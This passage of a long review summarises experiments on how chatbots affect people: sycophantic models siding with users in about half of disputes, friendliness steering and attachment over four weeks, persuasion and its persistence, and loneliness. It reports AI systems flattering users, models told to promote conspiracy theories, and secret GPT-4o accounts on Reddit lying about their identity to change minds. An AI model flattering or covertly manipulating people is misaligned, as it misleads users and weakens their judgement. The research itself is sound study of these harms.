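A sycophantic chatbot does nearly the opposite of what overit does, because it supports the user's account instead of testing it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common this is by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

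The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict like this and read one reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval, on seven-point scales.

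| Outcome | One reply, first experiment | One reply, second experiment | Eight-turn chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The difference also appeared in the messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

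A single reply about a quarrel participants had just read had a larger effect than an eight-turn chat about one of their own, probably because people have stronger opinions about their own quarrels. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted it more than people who thought an AI had written it, but the reply's approval affected both groups about equally. Knowing that flattery comes from an AI therefore seems to offer little protection against it.

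Cheng and colleagues measured these effects right after the chat and reported no follow-up. A person who feels blameless after a chat might apologise the next day, once they have calmed down or heard the other side.

### Flattery compared with what?

A bigger problem is that the comparison group received disapproval, so the one-point difference in the third experiment combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. The flattery may have done nothing while the criticism made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval.

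Ibrahim and colleagues, whose team includes two of the researchers who worked with Cheng, removed approving language from their neutral chatbot's replies by sending the model a second request. In their experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not increase how much people blamed the other person in a conflict, or reduce their willingness to take that person's perspective, compared with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the criticism. But the two teams asked different questions, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

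*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics such as gun control and abortion. In the first experiment, each of four groups talked to a different chatbot: ordinary GPT-4o, a version that agreed with them, a version that challenged them, or a chatbot that discussed cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

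Short chats with agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chats with disagreeing ones made them less so. The agreeing chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The study's abstract doesn't report the size of these effects or mention a follow-up. People saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, so they are unlikely to notice flattery and discount it.

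The third experiment tested two parts of sycophancy separately, one-sided facts and validation. The one-sided facts were the main reason people's attitudes became more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. This fits the experiments on conspiracy theories and politics, where facts also accounted for most of the persuasion. So a chatbot with a polite, restrained tone could still strengthen someone's opinion by choosing which facts to mention.

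In one three-week study, repeated flattery did not appear to inflate people's self-ratings more than a single chat does. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to discuss personal topics with a flattering or neutral chatbot 12 times over that period. At the end, the flattered group did not rate themselves significantly higher than the neutral group did, whether they compared themselves with the average person (a difference of 0.06) or with people they knew (0.11). The boost from each conversation may wear off before the next one.

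### When flattery comes with information

Ordinary chatbots may lead people away from their first instinct. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Participants first said which way they were leaning. A computer then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

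The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But compared with no chat, it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not leave people significantly further apart than no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the results, and 82.3% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

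Conlon and Schwardmann think the information in the chatbot's replies outweighed the flattery. A chatbot can warn an investor about a risk they have overlooked. Information is less likely to outweigh flattery in a personal quarrel, because the chatbot knows only what the user has told it about the quarrel and can't tell them, for example, what their sister meant by a remark.

The ordinary chatbot also made participants more confident that they had chosen well, by 0.12 standard deviations in decisions that depended on personal preference and 0.14 in those with a correct answer. A person can therefore become surer of themselves while moving away from their original view. Some of the extra confidence may be justified, since participants also became more accurate in the decisions with a correct answer.

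Some evidence conflicts with this. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this work as evidence that AI can heighten confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information in ways that favour existing beliefs.

### Could a chatbot install a limiting belief?

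A conversation that can help someone stop believing "I'm not good enough" might also create that belief. Nobody has tested this directly, but some evidence suggests it is possible. In the experiments with GPT-4o, chatbots raised belief in conspiracy theories about as well as they lowered it. The humility chat taught people a kind of self-doubt in 12 minutes, and their scores were still higher two weeks later. That doubt was mild, and the chat presented it as a virtue, so people had little reason to resist it.

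People may resist unflattering beliefs about themselves more than flattering ones. Conlon and Schwardmann cite earlier studies in which people sometimes gave more weight to good news about themselves than to bad news. Sycophancy also usually pushes people's view of themselves upwards. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user's statement but approves of the user.

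A greater risk is that a chatbot will strengthen a limiting belief that someone already holds. Menzel and colleagues warn that a model's tendency to agree is a problem when distressed users interpret events catastrophically. If someone writes that nobody will ever love them again, a sympathetic reply about how painful that must be can leave the prediction unchallenged. This can happen even when the user is not open to persuasion, because they supplied the belief themselves.

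Even overit could conceivably plant a negative self-belief, because its instructions require it to find one before moving on. A user who doesn't think badly of themselves might agree to a suggestion just to continue. The results show no sign that this was common, since people who used the chatbot were more likely to improve than people who only filled in surveys. But that comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out, and it measures distress instead of belief.

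Directly testing how long an instilled belief about oneself lasts would be unethical. Researchers would have to convince recently separated people that their partner left because they weren't good enough, then leave them believing it for weeks. In the conspiracy experiments, researchers could correct the false claims within minutes by presenting facts, but proving to someone that they are worth loving is much harder.

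Even the milder experiments have to avoid the most painful subjects. An earlier version of the sycophancy paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), explains that the live chats focused on relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit participants' distress. These chats therefore can't show how the same approving replies would affect someone deciding whether to leave a marriage or cut off a parent.

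## Companionship and attachment: one session against four weeks

Some effects of chatbots seem to need repetition. The best evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their paper, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, reports one experiment with a single session and another that lasted four weeks.

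In the longer experiment, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. In the shorter one, 1,506 other people had one session, and 86.5% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. A computer randomly assigned people in both experiments to discuss either personal matters, such as health and relationships, or British policy. It also randomly set how friendly their chatbot was.

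### Setting the friendliness

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, and used them to train a fixed list of numbers called a *steering vector*. Adding it to the model's own numbers makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely.

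The researchers tested the vector at five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At +1 they added the whole vector, at −1 they subtracted it, and at 0 they left the model unchanged. Replies at the positive end contained jokes, simulated emotions and made-up personal experiences, while those at the negative end were formal and impersonal. In a test with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily friendlier as the setting increased, and its replies stayed coherent.

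Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can undo them by asking the chatbot to behave differently. The steered model kept its setting in simulated attempts to do this. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 other models on the same scale. The typical one released in 2025 scored about 0.28, which is moderately friendly.

### After a month and after one session

The table compares friendly chatbots (settings above 0) with cold ones (settings below 0), and personal topics with political ones. The first four rows are in points on a 100-point scale and the rest in standard deviations.

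| Outcome | Comparison | After four weeks | A month after one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for AI companionship in future | Friendly minus cold | +5.83 | +1.29 (not significant) |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | Personal minus political | +7.50 | +2.70 (not significant) |
| Belief that AI is conscious | Friendly minus cold | +4.93 | +0.88 (not significant) |
| Sense that AI seems conscious | Friendly minus cold | +11.01 | Not reported |
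| Emotional health | Friendly minus cold | 0.00 | No detectable effect |
| Social health | Friendly minus cold | +0.04 (not significant) | No detectable effect |
| Emotional health | Personal minus political | −0.06 | No detectable effect |

Participants also took a small behavioural test at the end of their last session. They learned that the servers were about to shut down, and could either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Their pay was fixed, so they earned nothing extra for the time a goodbye took. After a month, 44% said goodbye. Kirk and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.02 for a month compared with one session, which implies that about 28% said goodbye after one session. They write that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month, but these rates make it about 1.6 times as likely.

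Participants were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other. This weakens the comparison of goodbye rates, because people willing to sign up for a month of daily chats may have been keener on chatbots from the start. It matters less for the figures in the table, because each compares randomly assigned groups within one experiment, and both experiments recruited representative samples from the same website.

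The timing of the surveys is a bigger problem. People in the four-week experiment answered right after their last conversation, while those in the single-session experiment answered about a month after their only one. If one session made people want AI companionship for just a week, the survey would have missed it. (The eight-week persuasion experiment may have had the opposite bias, because its single open conversation came at the end.) To separate the effect of repeated conversations from the effect of a recent one, researchers would have to survey the four-week group again after a month without the chatbot.

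The single-session estimates are also imprecise. The published *p*-value implies a margin of error from about −2.6 to 5.2 points around the 1.29-point estimate for companionship, so one session could have had most of the four-week effect without the experiment detecting it. The result for consciousness is firmer because its margin, from about −1.2 to 2.9 points, excludes the 4.93 points found after four weeks.

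Even so, the differences are all in the same direction, and together they are the best experimental support so far for the repeated-exposure assumption. They suggest that attachment to chatbots, and beliefs about what chatbots are, grow with use. They don't show that other effects, such as a change in a factual belief, also need many sessions.

### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research between *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes more and more while enjoying each one less.

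After every conversation, people rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. In the first session, they rated friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the friendly chatbots had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. The lift in mood after talking to a friendly chatbot also shrank over the month. On these measures, a first session has a larger effect than a typical later one.

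As a measure of wanting, participants rated each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher with friendly chatbots than with cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the friendlier settings. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. They may have felt sad that a pleasant, paid routine was ending, which is different from craving the chatbot. The question also measures regret at stopping more directly than it measures a drive to continue.

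Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat liking a chatbot less over time while wanting it more as a possible sign of dependency. Friendly chatbots led to this pattern in one more person for every 23 exposed than cold ones did, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Between friendly chatbots discussing personal topics and cold ones discussing politics, the difference was one person in every 11.

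This pattern is much weaker than a diagnosis of addiction, because the classification uses only the direction of each change. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts. Friendly chatbots also started with higher ratings, which left more room for a fall. A user whose enjoyment dropped from 80 to 75 can fit the pattern and still enjoy the chatbot more than someone who stayed at 60. The researchers also tested the 1-in-23 result only for an increase (*p* = 0.025), and it would be borderline in a test for a change in either direction.

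The method provides no evidence about one session, because a trend requires at least two measurements. It therefore can't show that a single conversation carries no risk of dependency, though one conversation with an ordinary chatbot probably doesn't often cause it.

Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate friendliness, around +0.5, and the friendliest setting put some people off. Of the settings tested, +0.5 was also the closest to the typical 2025 model.

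### What one session could have done unnoticed

The finding that one session had no detectable effect on emotional or social health is easy to overread. About 525 people with friendly chatbots and 525 with cold ones answered the follow-up survey. The smallest effect that an experiment with *n* people in each group can reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations, where "reliably" means an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. For 525 people per group, this is 0.17. The average online programme in the depression megastudy had an effect of 0.07 after four weeks, so an effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed.

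The 0.17 is somewhat too high, because Kirk and colleagues adjusted for how people had felt before the session, which removes much of the random variation. Judging by the margins of error in the four-week experiment, the adjustment would have lowered the smallest detectable effect to about 0.08 to 0.10. This is still a little larger than the average effect of those programmes, whose whole purpose was to reduce depression. The chatbot in this experiment was not designed to change anyone's mental health.

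Kirk and colleagues' experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the breakup chatbot's 0.26. But the control group in the breakup trial had no conversation, whereas Kirk and colleagues compared friendly chatbots with cold ones. Their comparison could not detect a benefit or harm from one conversation about personal problems if it was the same size with both kinds of chatbot.

Repeated conversations did little for mental health either. After four weeks, the chatbot's friendliness had made no difference to emotional or social health, and people who discussed personal topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The personal group was no worse off than people in the single-session experiment, while the political group had improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that discussing personal problems with the chatbot was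 a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm, but this relies on a comparison between the two experiments, which was not randomised.

### Other trials lasting days or weeks

In the best-known earlier trial, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Those who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, after adjusting for their starting scores.

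Participants decided for themselves how long to chat, so the link between longer use and loneliness may not be a dose effect. Someone having a bad month may have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The researchers did randomly assign the topic, and people given personal topics finished slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose their own. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether four weeks of ChatGPT was better or worse than none.

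Two smaller trials included such a group and found little overall effect on loneliness. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, but only 155 people finished, so the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 or larger.

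Four weeks later, 22% of the Replika group had used the chatbot again, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games. This suggests that a few weeks with a companion chatbot isn't enough to get most people hooked. But people who seek out a companion may react differently from people assigned one.

The other trial, described in the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), compared a chatbot with human company. Researchers assigned 296 new students to text another student, talk to a supportive chatbot called Sam or write a one-sentence diary entry every day for two weeks. Students felt less bad after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. As in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the improvement in mood after each chat did not lead to a lasting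 benefit.

Flattery may have a more lasting social effect. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had 12 conversations with a flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used a neutral one. Their satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (an effect size of 0.20). The flattered group spent as much time with others as the neutral group, but became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

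It is unclear how much of this required repetition. The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and stayed about the same over the three weeks. The effects of one conversation in the team's earlier experiment were about as large as those after 12 conversations, though they concerned different questions. But participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot from session to session, even though it kept no memory of previous conversations.

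In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial of relationship advice, closeness also grew, by about 0.19 standard deviations with each daily session. People disclosed more about themselves and became slightly more willing to follow the advice. Giving the chatbot information about the user did not make closeness grow faster. However, everyone in the trial used a chatbot and the analysis included only people who completed all five sessions, so some of the increase may have come from participants getting used to the task or the questions.

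### Two weeks without AI

If heavy use makes people lonelier, stopping should make them less lonely. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, one day. Software blocked access to more than thirty assistants.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks, and people in that group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, although only 442 participants answered that survey. The group's emotional state did not change significantly. Participants knew they had given up AI, so some may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly.

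Most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than company. Some said that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from stopping, but people who used it for longer each day did not. This fits the idea that the effect comes from habits built up over months.

Surveys over longer periods suggest the same but are weaker evidence. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found lower well-being among users of the chatbot platform Character.AI who used it mainly for companionship. But people with fewer friends were also more likely to use it this way, so they may have been lonely before they started. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed up Character.AI users after about a year and found that sustained use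 for companionship predicted lower well-being, partly through less contact with people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered again.

When chatbots cause loneliness by replacing human contact, the effect almost has to come from repeated use, because one 20-minute chat can replace at most 20 minutes with a friend, unless it persuades the person to stop seeing that friend.

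## How much one conversation could do: an estimate

The table lists the main results of the trials covered so far, which used different outcomes, control conditions and follow-up periods. The third column gives the first effect the researchers measured, in some trials weeks after the session. SD stands for standard deviations.

| Session and outcome | Control condition | First measured effect | Latest follow-up | Retention |
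|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat against a person's own conspiracy theory: belief | Unrelated chat | 16.8 points lower | 2 months: little change | 76% or more |
| Chat against an antisemitic theory: belief | Unrelated chat | 13.1 points lower | 38 days: about 6 points | 49% |
| Political chat, 2025 study: opinion | No persuasive chat | About 9 points | 1 month: 3 to 4 points | 36–42% |
| Political chat, 2026 study: opinion | Unrelated chat | 12.9 points | 5–10 months: 1.9 points | 14% |
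| Chat about humility: self-rated humility | Unrelated chat | 0.46 SD | 2 weeks: 0.41 SD | About 90% |
| Ten-minute online programmes: agency | Lesson about trout | 0.21 SD | 4 weeks: 0.08 SD | 38% |
| Approving chat about a quarrel: belief in being right | Disapproving chat | 1.03 points out of 7 | None | Unknown |
| Breakup chat: distress | Surveys only | 0.70 SD lower (1 week) | 5 weeks: 0.26 SD | 37–54% |
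| Ten-minute online programmes: depression | Lesson about trout | 0.07 SD lower (4 weeks) | None later | Unknown |
| Chat promoting a petition: signing | Neutral chat | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points | None | One-off act |
| Chat asking for a donation: share of £1 given | Non-political chat | 21.3 percentage points | 4.5 months: no detectable effect on a new donation | One-off act |
| Medical chatbot before an appointment: tests, users only | No chatbot link | About 16 percentage points | 3–6 months: about 9 points | About 59% |
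| Friendly chat: wish for AI companionship | Cold chat | 1.3 points (1 month), not significant | None later | Unknown |
| Brief alcohol advice: weekly drinking | Little or no advice | 22 grams less (6 months) | 1 year: 20 grams less | About 90% |
| Trauma debriefing: trauma symptoms | Mostly no debriefing | 0.11 SD worse (1–4 months), not significant | 6–13 months: 0.26 SD worse | Over 100% |

The debriefing figures come from different sets of trials, so the apparent growth in harm is uncertain. The hospital figures depend on the assumption that the link had no effect on patients who ignored it.

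Most of a change in political opinion seems to disappear within weeks, but a small part lasts much longer. If opinions kept moving back toward where they started as quickly as they did in the first month, less than 1% of the effect would remain after five months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained after five to ten months, and even the bottom of their margin of error is about 3%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and topics.

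### A range for each outcome

These ranges cover the average change in a group of trial participants, not the most that one person could change.

| Outcome | At once | After about a month | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specific belief or opinion | 7 to 17 points out of 100 | 3 to 13 points | Firm at once, fairly firm after a month |
| Self-view | 0.2 to 0.5 SD | 0.1 to 0.4 SD | Weak |
| Mood | 0.1 to 0.7 SD | 0 to 0.3 SD | Firm at the low end, weak at the high end |
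| An easy action | 5 to 21 percentage points | 0 to 16 percentage points | Firm at once, very weak after a month |

For beliefs, the low end of the range comes from conspiracy theories about recent events and the high end from theories people had held for longer. Some results fall outside this range. In the American experiment, voters' support for presidential candidates moved by only two to four points. The newest models moved people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory by up to 25 points, but that experiment had no control group. The range after a month applies to political arguments and corrections of false beliefs. Extending it to false beliefs that a chatbot has created is a guess.

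The range for self-view is based on questionnaires whose wording was often close to what the session had taught. The upper end of the one-month estimate comes from a trial that ended at two weeks.

For mood, the low end is more reliable because it comes from the depression megastudy, which was much larger than the breakup trial that produced the high end.

The immediate range for actions starts with giving the petition's organisation part of a bonus (4.9% of the bonus) and ends with donating to Save the Children. After a month, the top figure comes from people's own reports of having followed a chatbot's advice, and the bottom figure comes from the later donation, which neither the AI nor the canvassers affected.

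### Why a belief moves more than a mood

A conversation can address everything relevant to one belief or to the decision to sign one petition. But mood also depends on sleep, money, health and other people, and 20 minutes of talking leaves most of these unchanged.

A simple calculation shows how much this dilutes an effect. Suppose a session improves one of the nine symptoms on a depression questionnaire by 0.7 standard deviations and leaves the other eight alone. If all nine symptoms vary equally and each pair has a correlation of 0.4, the total score improves by

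0.7 / √(9 + 72 × 0.4) ≈ 0.11

standard deviations. A large effect on one symptom therefore looks tiny on the whole questionnaire. Similarly, the module about stress changed students' general belief far more than their judgement of the stress of an actual quiz.

Attachment, by contrast, seems to build up through habit. Four weeks with a friendly chatbot detectably increased people's wish for AI companionship, but one session did not.

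Part of the pattern comes from timing, however, because researchers usually measure beliefs and actions within minutes but depression weeks later. At the usual rate of fading, the open political conversation in the eight-week experiment would have an effect of about 0.14 after a month. That is between the effect of the online programmes on depression (0.07) and the effect of the breakup chat on distress (0.26). So after a month, only the change in conspiracy beliefs clearly stands out.

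### From a paid trial to an ordinary chat

Trials pay people for their attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to get them to engage as much with a persuasive AI outside a paid survey.

Willingness to take part matters in the same way. In the Chinese hospital, so few patients used the chatbot that the estimated effect on users was roughly five times the effect of offering it. Chen and colleagues caution that the larger figure applies only to patients who choose to use the chatbot when they can. People who ignore a link to a chatbot might react differently if they had to use it.

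As with political campaigns, both these discounts mainly reduce how many people a chatbot affects, not how much it changes someone who has the conversation.

Passive control conditions affect the mood estimates most. If attention and expectation caused half of the 0.26 effect that Menzel and colleagues found after a month, which is only a guess, what the chatbot said would account for the other 0.13. Most of the belief and petition experiments don't need this discount because their control groups also chatted with an AI.

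Self-reports may exaggerate any outcome that researchers can't observe. Signatures and donations are safer, and so are answers given months later.

Publication bias probably inflates the results of small trials more than those of large preregistered ones. Smaller effects have also been reported outside journals. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a test of voice conversations about party preferences, part of a study of more than 3,800 people in American states without a competitive Senate race. A week later, the effect of talking to the AI was 0.8%. The model was older, and people may hold on to their party more firmly than to a view on housing, but this result should be considered along with the more publicized ones.

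The chatbot's aim is the biggest reason to lower the estimate. In most of the experiments with large effects, researchers told the model which way to push people. Models that only gave advice about a charitable pledge or information about politics had no detectable effect on average.

A chatbot can still have side effects. Patients who had access to the hospital chatbot were less satisfied with their visit, found it harder to communicate with the doctor and were less inclined to follow medical advice. Chen and colleagues point out that this reluctance could spare some patients unnecessary treatment but lead others to refuse treatment they need.

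A reasonable guess is that a one-sided answer from a chatbot has half to all of the effect seen in the trials on someone who asks about a subject, or about 4 to 17 points immediately and 2 to 13 after a month. If the chatbot takes no side, the average change is probably close to zero, although individual users may still move in opposite directions. A similar estimate for actions would have no sound basis, because nobody has measured how often ordinary chatbots encourage people to do something they weren't already planning.

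### Reasons to expect larger effects

Trials rarely include people in crisis. Participants in the breakup trial had separated almost 18 months earlier on average, and 31.5% were already in a new relationship. Someone whose partner left that evening may be much easier to help or harm. Trauma debriefing seemed to do the most damage to people who were most upset at the start. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population, and they note that reports of mental health crises among chatbot users suggest vulnerable people can come to harm. But distress does not always make people more compliant, since people with the most severe problems were the least likely to say they had followed GPT-4o's personal advice.

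Users also choose their own topics, which could increase the effect because people ask when they are undecided or about to act. It could also reduce the effect, because people know more about their own lives than about an imaginary dilemma. Approval from a chatbot affected people's judgement of an imagined quarrel more than their judgement of a real one of their own.

Trust is another reason. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against participants' views on matters such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. Experiments on conspiracy theories found no such difference when researchers described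 the AI as a human expert. People may care more about defending a conspiracy theory than a preferred time for exercise, or they may have deferred to the supposed expert.

A misleading conversation can also raise trust in AI. When Costello and colleagues told a model to promote conspiracy theories, participants' trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.37 points when the model argued against them.

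Hardly any experiment has lasted as long as the longest real conversations. The persuasion trials typically ran for 5 to 15 minutes, and nobody knows how much a model could change someone in five hours. A longer conversation allows more arguments and more disclosure, but it also gives people time to get bored, notice mistakes or look something up. Among short online programmes, the longer ones did no better, so there is little reason to estimate the effect of five hours by multiplying the effect of ten minutes by 30.

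Newer models may be more persuasive too. Studies take months to run and publish, so even the 2026 results come from models that developers have since replaced. Experiments may also understate what a model can do. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, compares two tests based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at around the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, these reached about the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. The tests measured different things, and the secret accounts lied about who they were, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor. The lying made the experiment unethical, but Linch argues that it also made the results more realistic, because people who use AI to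 manipulate others will lie too.

More capable models are not always more dangerous in this respect. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against conspiracy theories when researchers told it to promote them.

### The missing persuasion

If AI is this persuasive, its effects should be visible outside experiments, but Tadepalli argues that they mostly aren't. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly, and polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had caused a late swing, the polls should have underestimated the Republicans instead.

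Foreign influence operations have also done poorly. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli concludes that experiments test "easy-mode persuasion", in which people volunteer their attention and may not hold their views very strongly.

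Simon likewise thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that if AI were already as good as professionals at persuasion in general, people in sales and marketing should have adopted it as eagerly as programmers have. Instead, they seem to use it about as much as other office workers do.

The evidence from elections is weaker than it looks. An advertisement made with AI, unlike a chatbot, can't answer a voter's objections. Too many things also affect an election result for a polling error to show whether any one of them made a difference.

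Low reach alone could explain why nobody has noticed an effect. If the 1.7% of targeted voters who replied to one campaign's chatbot each moved by ten points out of 100, the average change among all targeted voters would be

0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points.

No poll could detect an effect this small. According to Tadepalli, 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. They were only two or three in every thousand targeted voters, but they spent far longer with the chatbot than participants in the trials did.

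*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremists using it to recruit. These reports show that people are trying to influence others with AI, but, as AISI acknowledges, they do not show how effective the AI was.

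Linch gives real-world results more weight than experiments. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including long relationships and building movements, and places current AI between an average person and an average professional at it. Linch also expects that AI could soon surpass the best human persuaders, a forecast that the present lack of visible effects can neither confirm nor refute.

Some effects would not show up in elections or polls, such as a chatbot convincing someone to stop taking a medicine, or thousands of chatbots pushing their users in different directions.

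### Small averages and extreme outcomes

A small average change can still matter when many people use chatbots. Suppose scores on a questionnaire about mental health follow a bell curve and 5% of people are beyond the threshold for a clinical problem. That threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If one conversation made everyone worse by 0.1 standard deviations, the share beyond the threshold would be

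1 − Φ(1.645 − 0.1) ≈ 6.1%,

where Φ again gives the share of a bell curve below a value. That is about 11,000 more people per million.

This is only an illustration, because no trial has shown that an ordinary chat makes people 0.1 standard deviations worse. Kirk and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of British adults and found that 33% had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. That would be about 18 million of Britain's roughly 55 million adults. If each of them had one conversation with that effect, about 200,000 more people would be beyond the threshold. An equal improvement would move about 170,000 back below it.

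The same average change can also come from very different individual outcomes. The table compares the uniform shift with two other possibilities, assuming that how much a person changes is unrelated to where they started. The last column uses a more extreme threshold, three standard deviations above the average, which about one person in 740 exceeds at the start.

| What the conversation does | Average change | Extra people per million beyond the 5% threshold | Extra people per million beyond the extreme threshold |
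|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets worse by 0.1 SD | 0.1 SD worse | 11,000 | 500 |
| One person in ten gets worse by 1 SD, the rest stay the same | 0.1 SD worse | 21,000 | 2,100 |
| Half get worse by 0.2 SD, half improve by 0.2 SD | Zero | 3,400 | 270 |

When the harm falls on one person in ten, about twice as many people cross the ordinary threshold and about four times as many cross the extreme one. More people can end up seriously unwell even when the average effect is zero.

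Some evidence suggests that effects vary from person to person. When a model promoted a conspiracy theory, for example, 7% of people moved by at least 40 points. Some of that variation is probably noise in people's answers, and nobody has measured how much lasting harm to mental health varies between people.

Most trials would be too small to detect these changes. Researchers would need about 6,500 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 5% to 6.1%. Even the depression megastudy had only about 500 in each programme.

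## Risk assessment that counts only repeated exposure

The most serious cases that journalists, doctors and lawyers have linked to chatbots came after weeks or months of use, and trials are too small to show how often serious harm follows a single conversation. As a result, only repeated use can seem dangerous. Some rules in the chatbot laws of New York, California and the European Union depend on this assumption, though the laws do not state it outright.

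### What the laws count

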